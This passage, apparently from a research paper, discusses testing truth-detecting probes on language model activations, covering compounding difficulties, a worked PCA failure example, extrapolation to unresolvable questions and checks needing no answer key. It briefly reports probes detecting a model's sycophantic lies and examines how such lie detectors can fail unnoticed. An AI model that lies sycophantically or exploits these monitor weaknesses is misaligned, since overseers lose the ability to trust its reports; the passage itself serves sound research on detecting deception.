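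Conversational training partly caused the failure. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethics) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the model's conversational training and 0.62 after it. A researcher who studies unresolvable questions should therefore repeat the tests on the exact version of the model that will answer those questions.

### Adding difficulties one at a time

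Researchers could instead add the features in the table gradually, measure how much each reduces a probe's accuracy, and estimate the accuracy when all of them are present. Canavan and colleagues took a first step by testing misleading features, unbalanced training sets and questions without answers in separate experiments. Poulis and colleagues similarly tested the effect of the number of steps needed to check a statement.

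The accuracy a probe loses to several difficulties at once need not equal the sum of its losses to each one alone. If it did, a probe that starts at 90 percent accuracy and loses 5, 4 and 6 points to three difficulties would keep 75 percent. PCA, for example, picks the direction along which the data vary most. Suppose the variance due to truth is 1 when half the training claims are true and 0.51 when 85 percent are true, while the variance due to political leaning is 0.4 in ordinary data and 0.6 in data with more political content. Either change alone leaves truth with the larger variance, but both together make political leaning the larger, so PCA picks that direction instead.

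| Training data | Variance due to truth | Variance due to politics | Direction PCA picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.4 | Truth |
| 85 percent true | 0.51 | 0.4 | Truth |
| More political | 1 | 0.6 | Truth |
| Both changes | 0.51 | 0.6 | Politics |

The two changes together make PCA fail completely, although neither alone affects which direction it picks. Testing them separately would therefore suggest that the method is robust, so experimenters should test combinations, at least in pairs. Seven features make 21 pairs and 128 possible combinations, and testing that many is feasible for a linear probe if somebody can build the datasets.

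The approach also assumes that the list of difficulties is complete. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could do well on their datasets and still fail on real tasks for reasons nobody foresaw, and that without correct answers such failures could go unnoticed. Cooney sketches the argument developers would need to support a claim about what a particular model believes. It combines a detector's measured rate of missed lies with assumptions about how well that rate carries over to real use, and several of those assumptions have little support so far.

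How far experimenters can extrapolate a measured decline depends on why the question is unresolvable. If the evidence is not yet available, they can compare questions whose answers arrive after one, three and five years, then extrapolate modestly to ten. If the evidence is lost, they can use cases in which people thought it was lost until, for example, a letter turned up in an archive, although such cases may be unusual. They cannot extrapolate in this way to questions that may have no fact to find, because every test question has an answer, however hard it is to obtain.

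A steep decline is informative in all these cases, because if a probe fails when the experimenter adds two or three of the features, there is no reason to trust it on questions that have all seven.

### Checks that need no answer key

Unresolvable questions can themselves expose some probe failures. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest using claims about which no model could reasonably have a firm belief, such as that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. Nobody knows whether this is true, but confidence in it should clearly be about 50 percent. If a probe gives extreme scores to many such claims, its scores do not measure confidence. A CCS probe might well fail this test, since its training rewards extreme scores. Passing would be weaker evidence that a probe's scores do measure confidence, because few unresolvable questions are as evenly balanced as this one and the probe might be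 responding only to the words "even number".

In some subjects, people can also recognize an error without being able to find the right answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare models on mathematics that people may be unable to check in full. One model answers a question, and others look for a specific mistake, such as a step that has a counterexample. A person may have to judge whether the alleged mistake is real, but never has to confirm that the whole answer is correct. If the mistake is real, the answer is wrong, but if these models find none with the time and effort allowed, stronger critics might still refute the answer.

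A truth probe produces a score with no reasoning for critics to attack, so applying this to a probe would take an extra step, such as asking the model to argue for the probe's verdict. This might help with an open conjecture in mathematics, but it would help much less with Caesar's motives or machine sentience, where critics can rarely produce a decisive counterexample. Even a mistake in the argument would not show that the verdict was false, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.
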